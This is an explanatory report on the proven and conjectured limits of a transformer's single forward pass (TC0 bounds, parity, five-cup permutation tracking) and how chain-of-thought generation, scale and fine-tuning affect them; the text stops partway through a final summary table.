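# Do the limits of a transformer's single forward pass persist under step-by-step generation, scale and fine-tuning?

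## What a forward pass is, and four meanings of "cannot"

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly all large language models in use today, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, are transformers. A transformer produces text in small pieces, and it carries out the same number of sequential computational steps for each piece, however hard the question is. Computer scientists have used this fact to prove limits on what a transformer can compute if it must answer immediately. Most current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the limits do not apply to them in the same form.

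### From tokens to text

The model receives text as a list of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a transformer as an input layer followed by a stack of further layers. The input layer replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. The further layers then transform all the vectors, one layer after another.

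Each of these layers has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. In a language model, a position can read only itself and the positions before it. To update a position, attention scores its query against the key of each position it can read, using (query · key) / √(number of entries in the key). The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted average of the corresponding values. The second part is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

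After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token and selects one. A forward pass is this whole run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one next token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again on the longer text, which is autoregressive generation. If F stands for the forward pass and w₁ … wₙ for the input, then

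wₙ₊₁ = F(w₁ … wₙ), wₙ₊₂ = F(w₁ … wₙ₊₁), and so on.

The tokens that a model writes between the question and its answer are its chain of thought, or "chain" for short.

The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a transformer can take in one forward pass. Each layer reads what the layer below it computed, at the same position or an earlier one, and no information flows from a higher layer to a lower one. A model with 80 layers therefore has at most 80 steps in which one result can build on another. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. With ten thousand tokens, the model can work on ten thousand positions in parallel, but it still has only 80 sequential steps.

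Writing a token changes this, because the new token enters at the bottom layer of the next pass. Whatever the model worked out in the top layer can then influence 80 more steps through the choice of token. Only the token's identity returns to the bottom layer, and that is one choice among perhaps a hundred thousand, or about 17 bits. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this into a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation that a model can perform without going through a readable intermediate step such as a written token.

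### What scale and further training change

The matrices inside the layers consist of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The weights don't change while people use the model.

Developers can scale up a model by increasing its width, its depth or its training data. A wider model has longer vectors and more attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that work side by side), so each step can do more. A deeper model has more layers and therefore more steps, for example 160 instead of 80. More training data changes only the values of the weights. Whatever the model's size, its number of layers is fixed once it is built, so a model with 160 layers has 160 whether the problem is twenty lines long or twenty thousand.

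Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods usually change the weights but not the number of layers. They can also change what the model writes before it answers and how long that text is, and therefore how many forward passes it uses on a question.

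Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, built this distinction into their version of the measure. By definition, one can calculate it before training starts, from the architecture, the training recipe and the way the developer will deploy the model, and prompting, reinforcement learning and distillation (training on another model's outputs) do not affect it. They found empirically that among models with downloadable weights, the measure closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly over recent years.

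### Circuits and complexity classes

Theorists study what a transformer can compute in a fixed number of steps by comparing it with a circuit, which is a network of gates without loops. Each gate computes a simple function, such as AND, OR or NOT, of the bits it receives, and the last gate produces the output. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through, one after another, before it reaches the output, so depth counts the steps that must happen in sequence. The comparison is suitable because transformers, as Kolaitis and Sengupta observe, also compute in parallel through a fixed number of stages.

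A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and a simple rule must be able to generate them. The relevant measure is how the circuits' size and depth grow with n. In the three circuit classes below, size may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The two classes after those describe ordinary computer programs.

| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
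|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth; AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR take any number of inputs | Does a string of bits contain a 1 anywhere? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1 | Is the number of 1s in the string odd? |
| NC1 | AND and OR gates with two inputs each, and NOT gates; depth grows with the logarithm of n | Is a nested formula such as (true AND false) OR true true? |
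| L | A program whose working memory grows with the logarithm of n | Does a route connect two towns on a map of two-way roads? |
| P | A program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n | What does a given circuit output on a given input? |

Each class contains the ones above it. TC0 is provably larger than AC0 because it contains the odd-or-even problem, known as parity, and AC0 does not. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, to compute parity, fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need a size that eventually exceeds every power of n. Majority gates make parity easy because, with some constant inputs added, each one can test whether the string has at least k ones. A circuit can run this test for every k in parallel and then check whether the exact count equals any odd number.

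Nobody has proved a separation above TC0, and it is even open whether TC0 equals P. Most theorists believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) states explicitly that this is a conjecture. It remained unproved in 2026. In November of that year Anthropic released a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, everything a transformer computes in one forward pass lies in TC0, so the claim that some task in NC1 is beyond a single pass usually rests on the conjecture that NC1 is larger than TC0.

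The classes also concern inputs of every length. Strobl and colleagues defend this choice in their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), arguing that fixing a maximum length leaves only finitely many inputs and makes many of the classes collapse into one. Membership in a class therefore settles little about any particular length. If a problem lies outside TC0, a given transformer must fail on some input in a single pass, but we can't tell from the class alone whether that input has 20 symbols or 20 million.

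### Five cups

Permutation tracking, which means finding the final order of some objects after a list of rearrangements, is a convenient test case for all of this. It resembles the shell game, which the benchmark *MET-Bench* (2025) uses to test language models. In that game, a ball lies under one of three cups, someone swaps the cups in pairs, and the player must point to the cup with the ball at the end. The version of permutation tracking used here has five cups, and the player must give the final place of every one. Research papers call permutation tracking the word problem of a group, and the group for five objects is S5.

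Label the cups A to E and make four swaps:

- Start: A B C D E
- Swap places 1 and 3: C B A D E
- Swap places 3 and 5: C B E D A
- Swap places 2 and 4: C D E B A
- Swap places 1 and 2: D C E B A

Cup A ends in the fifth place. The order of the swaps matters: if the second swap had come before the first, the row after two swaps would have been E B A D C instead of C B E D A. Order doesn't matter for parity, which is like following a light switch through a series of flips, where you only need to know the number of flips. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) treats both as cases of state tracking, which means keeping track of a hidden state through a sequence of updates.

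Going through the list from left to right takes one step per swap. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes a quicker method that a transformer could use, which merges neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement before applying them to the cups. The first two swaps together send the cup in place 1 to place 5, the one in 5 to 3 and the one in 3 to 1. The last two send 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 1. Neither merge depends on the other, so both can happen at the same time. Joining their results gives 1 to 5, 2 to 4, 3 to 2, 4 to 1 and 5 to 3, which is again D C E B A. Four swaps take two rounds of merging, and 1,024 swaps take ten. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length, as NC1 permits, whereas a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

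The example uses five cups rather than three because a fixed-depth circuit with majority gates can solve the three-cup problem, as Li and colleagues note. For five or more cups, David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is complete for NC1, which means that every other problem in NC1 can be converted into it. A fixed-depth circuit family that solved the five-cup problem at every length would therefore solve everything in NC1, and the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would be false. In this report, "serial" problems are those like this one, whose steps seem to depend on one another, so that fixed-depth circuits are believed unable to solve them at every length.

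The structure of this example also appears in less artificial tasks. Merrill and colleagues show that it is part of following a chess game from a list of moves (each written as a starting and a target square), evaluating a short Python program that swaps entries in a list, and tracking who holds which coin in a story. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that tracking a fixed number of moving objects across video frames is in NC1, and it encodes the five-object problem in such a video.

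### Four things that "cannot" may mean

Suppose a model reads a list of 200 cup swaps and gives the wrong final order. Someone who concludes that the model cannot track the cups could mean any of four things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

It may mean that the model cannot do the task in one forward pass. The same weights might still succeed if the model wrote down the row after every swap. One can test this by asking the same model the same questions twice, once requiring an immediate answer and once allowing a chain of thought. A wrong answer is hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens the model wrote before it.

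A much stronger claim is that no weights could do it. This claim covers every possible setting of the weights in a given kind of network under stated resources, such as a number of layers, a numerical precision and a number of tokens before the answer. Such a limit is architectural and belongs to expressivity, the study of what some setting of the weights can compute, whether or not training would find it. Experiments cannot establish an architectural limit, since each trained model is only one of an astronomical number of settings. Fortnow describes the same difficulty for P versus NP in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proof that P and NP differ would have to show that no set of weights, and no other efficient algorithm, can solve a problem like finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network. A single set of weights that works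 at every length the claim covers would refute an architectural limit, but a good score on lists of 200 swaps does not show that a model works at all those lengths.

Suitable weights may exist, but training may not find them. This is a question of learnability, which concerns what a training procedure can reach with a feasible amount of data and computation. The survey by Strobl and colleagues cites experiments in which transformers failed to learn parity even on strings of 2 to 50 bits. Such a failure alone doesn't show whether the weights don't exist or training missed them. A construction on paper that specifies working weights would settle the question by showing that they exist. Repeated training runs with different data and starting points also help, because a single run can be misleading. Li and colleagues found that their models learned one of two mechanisms for tracking permutations,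 that chance largely determined which, and that the mechanism learned sometimes made a significant difference on long sequences.

Merrill and colleagues make both kinds of claim. They cite earlier work by two of them showing that, given the conjecture, transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot express permutation tracking. They prove the same for common state-space models, a rival type of network that carries a running state along the text. In their experiments, neither type learned the task with a fixed number of layers. The experiments agree with the theory, but on their own they would be weak support for it, because the transformers also struggled with easier tracking problems for which nobody knew whether suitable weights exist.

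Finally, the model may be able to do the task, but unreliably. A forward pass is deterministic, but selecting the next token usually involves a random draw, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on another. To measure reliability, we can plot the success rate over many attempts against the number of swaps and compare it with guessing. A random guess is right one time in five for the place of one cup and one time in 120 for the whole order. A model that names the whole order correctly in 90 of 100 attempts at 200 swaps is far above chance, and its ten errors are poor evidence that it cannot do the task.

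The question is which of these four claims the known limits of a single forward pass support once a model generates text step by step, is scaled up or is fine-tuned. Two common inferences depend on the answer. One is that a model's failure reveals a limit of its architecture. The other is that transformers have no limits that matter, because there is a theorem that they can compute anything computable with long enough chains.

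## What is proved about a single forward pass

### Parity and nested brackets

The best-known early limit on transformers comes from Michael Hahn's 2020 paper *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. Hahn proved that no transformer with hard attention and a fixed number of layers can do either of two tasks correctly at every input length. One is parity, the odd-or-even problem. The other is checking whether two types of bracket nest correctly, as they do in ( [ ] ) but not in ( [ ) ].

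Hard attention simplifies the attention in real models by having each head copy the value from the single highest-scoring position instead of taking a weighted average. Hahn showed that one can fix a small share of the input bits so that each first-layer head copies from one of only a few positions, whatever the values of the remaining, free bits. Each vector after the first layer then depends on a bounded number of free bits. Fixing more bits in the same way for each later layer leaves a network whose output depends on a bounded number of bits, although the number of free bits still grows with the length of the input. In a long enough input, some free bit therefore has no influence on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity of the string but not the network's answer, so the network is wrong on one of the two strings.

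Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank reached the same conclusion in 2022 by comparing transformers to circuits. They proved that transformers with this kind of attention can compute only what AC0 circuits can, and AC0 circuits cannot compute parity.

The softmax transformers in use can compute parity, although people often shorten Hahn's result to "transformers cannot compute parity". Kolaitis and Sengupta list three kinds of attention that theorists study, two hard and one softmax, and note that only softmax is widespread in practice. Parity and nested brackets are both in TC0, so a bound of TC0 excludes neither. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak wrote down weights for a softmax transformer that computes parity at every length. Its first layer averages the bits to get k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the input length. Each position i then compares its position code, i/n,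 with k/n, and only position k gets a mark. The second layer checks whether the marked position is even or odd.

Hahn proved a weaker result for softmax attention. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, flipping one of n input bits changes the output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, so the network's confidence in its answer approaches 50% as strings get longer. Chiang and Cholak got around this limit with layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each vector and can magnify tiny differences. Kolaitis and Sengupta caution that layer normalization can drastically change a transformer's expressive power, depending on how one models it. Hahn's softmax result may help explain why transformers are hard to train on parity, but it doesn't show that no suitable weights exist.

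### Why a forward pass lies in TC0

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that everything a softmax transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision computes in one forward pass lies in TC0. Log precision means that each number inside the network has a bit length proportional to the logarithm of the input length n. The proof replaces each operation in the network with a small circuit and then counts the depth of the combined circuit.

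Most of the operations take only a few numbers as input, and a circuit can compute each of these operations with a lookup table. If each number has c·log₂ n bits, for some constant c, it has 2^(c·log₂ n) = n^c possible values, so a table of any function of one number has n^c rows. Each row has an AND gate that outputs 1 when the input matches that row, and each output bit has an OR gate that combines the rows in which that bit is 1. The circuit is two or three gates deep, and its size is a fixed power of n. A function of two numbers needs n^(2c) rows, which is still a fixed power of n.

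Attention's averaging step adds n numbers at once, and a lookup table for all their combinations would be far too large. Majority gates handle this step instead. They can count bits, as in parity, and a standard result in circuit theory shows that they can also add n numbers in a fixed number of steps.

| Part of a layer | What it computes | How a circuit does it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values | Products of a vector with fixed matrices | Lookup tables and sums |
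| Scores | Query · key, scaled, for each pair of positions | Up to n² copies of one small circuit, side by side |
| Weights before scaling | The exponential of each score | Lookup table |
| Weighted average | A sum over n positions, divided by another such sum | Majority gates for the sums, a lookup table for the division |
| Feed-forward network | A fixed function of one vector | Lookup tables and sums |

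Each row of the table has a depth that does not depend on n, so a whole layer has some fixed depth k. Longer inputs make the circuit wider but not deeper. L layers have depth k·L, plus a constant for turning the last vector into a token. If k were 30, an 80-layer model would correspond to circuits of depth 2,400 plus that constant at every input length.

The theorem is an upper bound. It shows that a forward pass can compute only functions in TC0, not that it can compute all of them.

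### What the assumptions do

The depth is constant because the number of layers is fixed. The argument fails if the number of layers grows with the input, but a deployed model has the same number of layers for every input.

The assumption of log precision fits real models less clearly, because they store numbers in a fixed format, often 16 bits, that does not expand for longer inputs. Telling n positions apart, or representing a weight of 1/n, takes roughly log n bits. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, so the assumption is fairly close to practice at the lengths people use.

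The bound is stricter when the number of bits is constant. Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu, Denny Zhou and Tengyu Ma proved in 2024 that transformers fall into AC0 if they round to constant precision after every operation. A running total in such a network stops growing once it is so large that rounding erases each small term added to it, so the network cannot count over long inputs. A transformer therefore provably cannot compute parity in one pass with constant precision, but it can with log precision, so any claim about this limit needs to specify the precision.

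Chiang showed in *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) that softmax transformers remain in TC0 even if the number of bits of precision grows as a fixed power of the input length n. A network would need infinite precision to leave the class this way.

Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, give an example of how much exactness matters. They study plain feed-forward networks that receive n bits and must output a product with one factor per bit. The factor for bit i is 1 if the bit is 0 and the square root of the i-th prime if the bit is 1. A network of constant width can do this with n + 1 layers. A network of depth d and width w can do it exactly only if w^d is at least proportional to 2^n, because its outputs are all combinations of about w^d fixed numbers, while none of the 2^n possible products is a rational combination of the others. But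 a TC0 circuit of size polynomial in n and N can compute the first N digits of the same product, so all the hardness is in digits that no physical computer would store.

### The five cups again

The TC0 bound rules out a particular task only if the task lies outside TC0. For permutation tracking, the argument relies on Barrington's theorem that the five-cup problem is NC1-complete. His proof also shows why the number of cups matters.

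Barrington converted logical formulas into lists of rearrangements. Let "rotate places 1, 2, 3" mean that the cup in place 1 moves to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3 and the one in place 3 to place 1. Now carry out two rotations and then undo them in the same order:

- Start: A B C D E
- Rotate places 1, 2, 3: C A B D E
- Rotate places 3, 4, 5: C A E B D
- Undo the first rotation: A E C B D
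- Undo the second rotation: A E B D C

This list can work as an AND gate for two bits, with the final order of the cups as its output. The first rotation and its undoing stay in the list only if the first bit is 1, and the second rotation and its undoing stay only if the second bit is 1. If either bit is 0, any remaining moves cancel out and the cups return to A B C D E. If both bits are 1, the cups end up as A E B D C.

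Together, the four moves again rotate three cups, this time those in places 2, 3 and 5. They can therefore replace a single rotation in the AND gate of a larger formula, and this substitution can be repeated through any number of levels. A NOT gate needs only one more fixed rotation at the end. Each level multiplies the length of the list by about four, so a formula with d levels becomes a list of roughly 4^d rotations. In NC1, d is proportional to log n, so the list's length is a fixed power of n. The method fails with three or four cups because the nested combinations cancel out entirely after a few levels.

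He and colleagues state more generally that the problem is complete for NC1 for every finite nonsolvable group, meaning one in which this kind of nesting never dies out. The smallest such group is A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce.

The limit on transformers then follows in three steps:

1. Whatever a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision computes in one forward pass lies in TC0.
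2. If such a transformer solved the five-cup problem at every length, TC0 would equal NC1, because the problem is complete for NC1.
3. TC0 and NC1 are not equal.

Theorists have proved the first two steps, and the third is the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, no setting of the weights lets a fixed-depth transformer track five cups through lists of every length in a single pass. If it is false, the argument fails, but transformers might still be unable to do the task for another reason.

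He and colleagues point out that the conjecture TC0 ≠ NC1, if true, guarantees failures at infinitely many input lengths but not at every large length. A family of circuits might in principle succeed at lengths 1,000, 1,000,000 and so on, and fail in between. To exclude this, they add the stronger assumption that every such family fails on some input at every sufficiently large length.

They also use that assumption to derive a hardness result for random lists, because any list can be disguised as a random one. For each pair of neighbouring steps, one chooses a random rearrangement, adds it to the end of the first step and adds its inverse to the beginning of the second. The final order stays the same (apart from a known change at the end, if one scrambles the last step too), but each step on its own now looks random. A circuit that solved nearly all random lists would therefore help to solve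 every list, so the difficulty cannot be confined to a few contrived inputs.

A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check while reading from left to right. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (2026) cites a known result that if TC0 and NC1 differ, as conjectured, then some regular language that is complete for NC1 lies outside TC0. The five-cup problem needs only enough memory to store one of 120 orders. So if any problem in NC1 is beyond a single forward pass because it lies outside TC0, then so is some problem that needs very little memory.

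### A bound without a conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first bound that holds for any fixed number of layers without relying on a conjecture like this one, though for a different task and a more restricted claim. Earlier unconditional bounds covered only a single layer, and for several years it seemed that any proof about many layers would need such a conjecture.

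Their task is to follow a trail through L lookup tables. A starting number i₀ picks an entry in the first table, z₁, and the entry contains another number, i₁. That number, together with a number w₁ from a query, picks an entry in the second table, and so on:

i₁ = z₁(i₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), …, i_L = z_L(w_(L−1), i_(L−1)).

The answer is i_L. The layout of the prompt makes this hard. The table used last, which is also the largest, comes first, the other tables follow in reverse order, and the query comes at the end. In a decoder, the type of transformer behind nearly all current language models, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The query and the results from the other tables are therefore unavailable at the positions that hold the largest table, so what the model computes there cannot depend on which entry will be needed.

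The proof treats the prompt's sections as players who exchange messages in L rounds, one per layer. If the model has H attention heads of dimension d and stores numbers with p bits, a section can receive at most 2·H·d·p bits per round for each of its tokens. The later sections are much shorter than the earlier ones, so they can receive only a small part of the information in the big tables.

Chen and colleagues then go through the layers one at a time. At each layer, they find a large set of contents for the tables near the start of the prompt that all lead to the same messages to the later sections, while the intermediate result can still take many values. After layer L, the last position has received identical information for many versions of the final table, so the model must give the same answer for all of them. But the query and the intermediate result could still point to any of many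 entries. For the model to be correct every time, these versions of the table would have to agree on all those entries. The set contains more tables than can meet that condition, so the model must give a wrong answer for at least one input.

The theorem gives the size a model needs. An L-layer decoder fails at the L-table task whenever

H·d·p ≤ n^(1/16^L),

where n is the length of the prompt. One extra layer removes the difficulty: a decoder with L + 1 layers can do the task with a size that grows only as a power of log n. Without the restriction to reading backwards, a number of layers proportional to log L is enough. The task is also easy for a one-layer model that writes down each intermediate result.

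The proof does not rely on the conjecture because it uses the model's small size and the one-way direction of attention, two restrictions that TC0 circuits don't have. Chen and colleagues show that proving a comparable bound for encoders (transformers in which every position can attend to every other) would bring a breakthrough in circuit theory.

The bound of Chen and colleagues is certain, but for any given number of tables, one more layer removes it, and the task stays inside TC0. The five-cup limit would hold for every fixed number of layers if TC0 ≠ NC1, which has not been proved.

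### The conjectures after October 2026

Theorists had good reason to review their conjectures in the autumn of 2026, because AI systems refuted three well-known ones in a single month. Two of these were the 3SUM hypothesis, that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² time, and the all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis, that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ time. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, working from a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced.

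The third was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with a proof formalized in the proof checker Lean. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16, without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes a simpler refutation, found by late November.

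Under a stronger version, SETH, no method would stay substantially faster than trying all 2^n assignments as the conditions get longer. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that SETH is also false, because it implies ETH. For conditions of any fixed length, OpenAI's new algorithm takes roughly 2^(n·log log n/√log n) steps, up to constants in the exponent.

None of the limits described so far in this section depends on any of these hypotheses. One of the earlier one-layer bounds that Chen and colleagues list concerns a version of the 3SUM task, but it is also unconditional. It limits what a small attention layer can compute, whereas the 3SUM hypothesis is about the running time of all algorithms.

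The refutations do affect results on how quickly a computer can carry out attention. Standard attention compares every pair of positions, which takes time proportional to n². *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Josh Alman and Zhao Song, 2023) proves that an algorithm can closely approximate attention in nearly linear time if the entries of the query and key matrices stay well below √log n. It also proves that if the entries reach the order of √log n, then under SETH no algorithm can do this in time n^(2−q) for any fixed q > 0. A quadratic lower bound for attention from Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues in 2022 also relies on SETH.

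The fast algorithm for small entries is unaffected. The lower bounds assume SETH, so its failure leaves them unproved, but it does not supply a fast algorithm for large entries. It may be possible to prove the lower bounds from the orthogonal vectors conjecture instead. This conjecture says that finding two vectors of bits with no 1 in the same place, one from each of two lists of n, takes time of about n². SETH implies the conjecture but not the other way round, so the conjecture could still be true even though SETH fails. These results concern how long a transformer takes to run, not what a forward pass can compute.

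The limit on permutation tracking depends on whether TC0 equals NC1, which appears to be still open in December 2026. In mid-2026, Krishnan and Mossel called it a central open problem to find an explicit function that polynomial-size threshold circuits of fixed depth cannot compute. Strong bounds are missing even for circuits of depth three. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results that OpenAI released in early October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles announces a proof that TC0 and NC1 are equal or different. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages*, from November, still treats a separation as hypothetical.

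A known obstacle to answering this question comes from the 1990s, when Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that a large family of proof methods, which they called natural proofs, would also break certain pseudorandom functions. These functions are simple to compute but look random to any efficient test. Krishnan and Mossel explain that such functions probably exist within TC0. If they do, no natural proof can separate TC0 from a larger class. They also show that the obstacle extends to neural networks. If the output is a yes or no and the weights have bounded precision, a proof that some explicit task needs ever more layers would solve the open problem about TC0. The missing step could still be small. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký proved in 2010 that the classes differ if, for one fixed ε > 0, evaluating logical formulas requires n^(1+ε) connections at every fixed depth, which is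 slightly more than linear.

Theorists are confident that TC0 ≠ NC1 largely because nobody has found a way to flatten NC1 computations into a fixed number of steps. Much of the confidence in ETH was of the same kind, and ETH was false. This is a reason to be a little less confident in TC0 ≠ NC1 than theorists were before October 2026, though it isn't direct evidence against the conjecture.

### Theorems about all lengths, and inputs of one length

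The ETH refutation also illustrates how little an asymptotic theorem may imply for inputs of practical size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the stated running time simply tries all the assignments until the input reaches 2^131071 variables and clauses. The algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search on any input that fits into a computer, even though ETH is false and every lower bound that assumed it has lost its premise.

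Impossibility theorems can have the same gap. Take a model with 64 attention heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, so that H·d·p = 131,072, or 2^17. With one layer, the bound of Chen and colleagues applies once n^(1/16) reaches 2^17, which requires a prompt of 2^272 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With two layers, it requires 2^4352 tokens. The theorem therefore does not predict a failure on any prompt of realistic length, although the true threshold may be far lower, since the proof is designed for generality rather than good constants.

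The five-cup argument does not establish how long a list of swaps must be before a transformer must fail. Merging neighbouring swaps suggests that even the shortest such list could be long. If one round of merging took four layers, 80 layers would allow twenty rounds, enough for about a million swaps.

If the conjecture is true, training and fine-tuning cannot remove the five-cup limit. But the limit does not explain why an 80-layer model would get a list of 200 swaps wrong, because it does not rule out other weights with which the same 80 layers would get every list of 200 swaps right.

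## How generating step by step escapes the bound

When a model writes a chain of thought, the TC0 bound still limits each forward pass, but the whole computation gains sequential steps as the chain grows.

### Counting the generated tokens

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) classify problems by how many tokens a transformer may generate to solve them. On an input of length n, the model generates t(n) tokens, the last of which is the answer. CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer solves this way, using the same weights for every input length and always choosing the most probable token. The transformer's numbers have a bit length proportional to log(n + t(n)), because it must distinguish positions in the chain as well as in the input.

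### Five cups with a chain

For the five cups, a suitable chain records the order after each swap. Two of the five places can trade cups in ten ways, and the cups can stand in 120 orders, so the model needs ten tokens for the swaps and 120 for the orders. Given the four swaps from the earlier example, it writes four tokens, one for each new order:

CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA, DCEBA.

Each pass needs only the last order and the next swap, which it combines using a table of 120 × 10 = 1,200 rows. A circuit for this table has one AND gate per row and one OR gate for each bit of the result, and the same circuit works for a list of any length. A list of n swaps takes n passes, one after another. If the circuit for one pass has depth D, the whole computation has a depth of about n·D. This depth grows with n, so the argument that put a single pass in TC0 no longer applies. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers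 to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes writing a token as resetting the depth of a result to zero, because the result goes back in at the bottom layer.

The model must also find the right swap: to write the order after swap number j, it has to look up swap number j in the input. Attention computes averages, so it produces counts as fractions such as j/i, with a denominator that depends on the position i. Fractions with different denominators are hard to match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalization, in a device they call the layer-norm hash. Let φ(a, b) be the vector (a, b, −a, −b), rescaled to length 1. Only the ratio of a to b matters, so φ(j/i, 1/i) equals φ(j, 1) at every position i. If a query contains φ(q, 1) and a key contains φ(k, 1), their product is

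(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which is 1 if q = k and smaller otherwise. Hard attention then selects the position where the numbers match. The margin is thin: for q = 3 and k = 4 the product is 0.997, and for 100 and 101 it differs from 1 only in the ninth decimal place.

The same construction works for every regular language. For an input of n symbols, the chain records the state of the finite-memory machine after each symbol, and one more token states whether the input is in the language, so n + 1 tokens are enough. If TC0 and NC1 differ, there are regular languages that no fixed-depth transformer can recognize in a single pass. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and it assumes that every token in the chain is correct.

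### Why a few tokens add nothing

A chain whose length stays constant while the input grows does not take a transformer out of TC0. If a model with a vocabulary of V tokens writes a constant number T of tokens before its answer, it can write only V^T different chains, and a circuit can have a separate branch for each. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the full argument.

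The branch for a particular chain z₁ … z_T contains T copies of the single-pass circuit. The first copy receives the input and checks that the model's next token would be z₁. The second receives the input followed by z₁ and checks that the next token would be z₂, and so on. The copies run in parallel because the branch takes all the tokens as given. One further copy computes the answer. The model always chooses its most probable token, so exactly one branch passes all its checks, and a layer of OR gates outputs that branch's answer. The full circuit is only a few gates deeper than the single-pass circuit. It is about T·V^T times as large, but this factor does not depend on the length of the input.

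With a fixed vocabulary, the argument also covers chains whose length grows logarithmically with n. If T = c·log₂ n, the number of branches is V^T = n^(c·log₂ V), a fixed power of n. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that a transformer that generates a logarithmic number of tokens is still in TC0, or in AC0 if its precision is constant.

Three tokens may well help a real model handle longer lists of swaps than it could in one pass. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the circuit that replaces those tokens has 10¹⁵ branches, far more than any model could contain. But if the task lies outside TC0, three tokens cannot give the model a method that works at every length.

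Sampling many short chains and taking a vote does not help either. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a network made of two separate, identical parts. Given a list of the connections and a starting point, the model must decide which one of two candidate points is connected to the start. A single chain of polynomial length can solve this problem by exploring the network outwards from the start. If the model instead writes many independent chains of constant length and takes the majority answer, the whole procedure stays in TC0 as long as the number of chains is at most a fixed power of n, because majority gates can count the votes. If TC0 does not contain all of L, the accuracy of this procedure approaches 50% as the networks grow.

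### What longer chains can do

Merrill and Sabharwal relate CoT(t(n)) to the time and memory that ordinary programs need. Let TIME(t) be the problems that a simple program can solve in about t steps, and SPACE(s) the problems it can solve with about s cells of memory. Then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

and, up to logarithmic factors, CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

The two upper bounds come from a program that simulates the transformer. To save memory, the program stores only the generated tokens and recomputes everything else as needed. The recomputation takes memory proportional to log n. To save time, the program instead stores the keys and values from all earlier positions and runs n + t(n) passes, each attending to up to n + t(n) positions.

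| Tokens generated | What transformers can solve | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A constant number | Nothing outside TC0 | Log precision |
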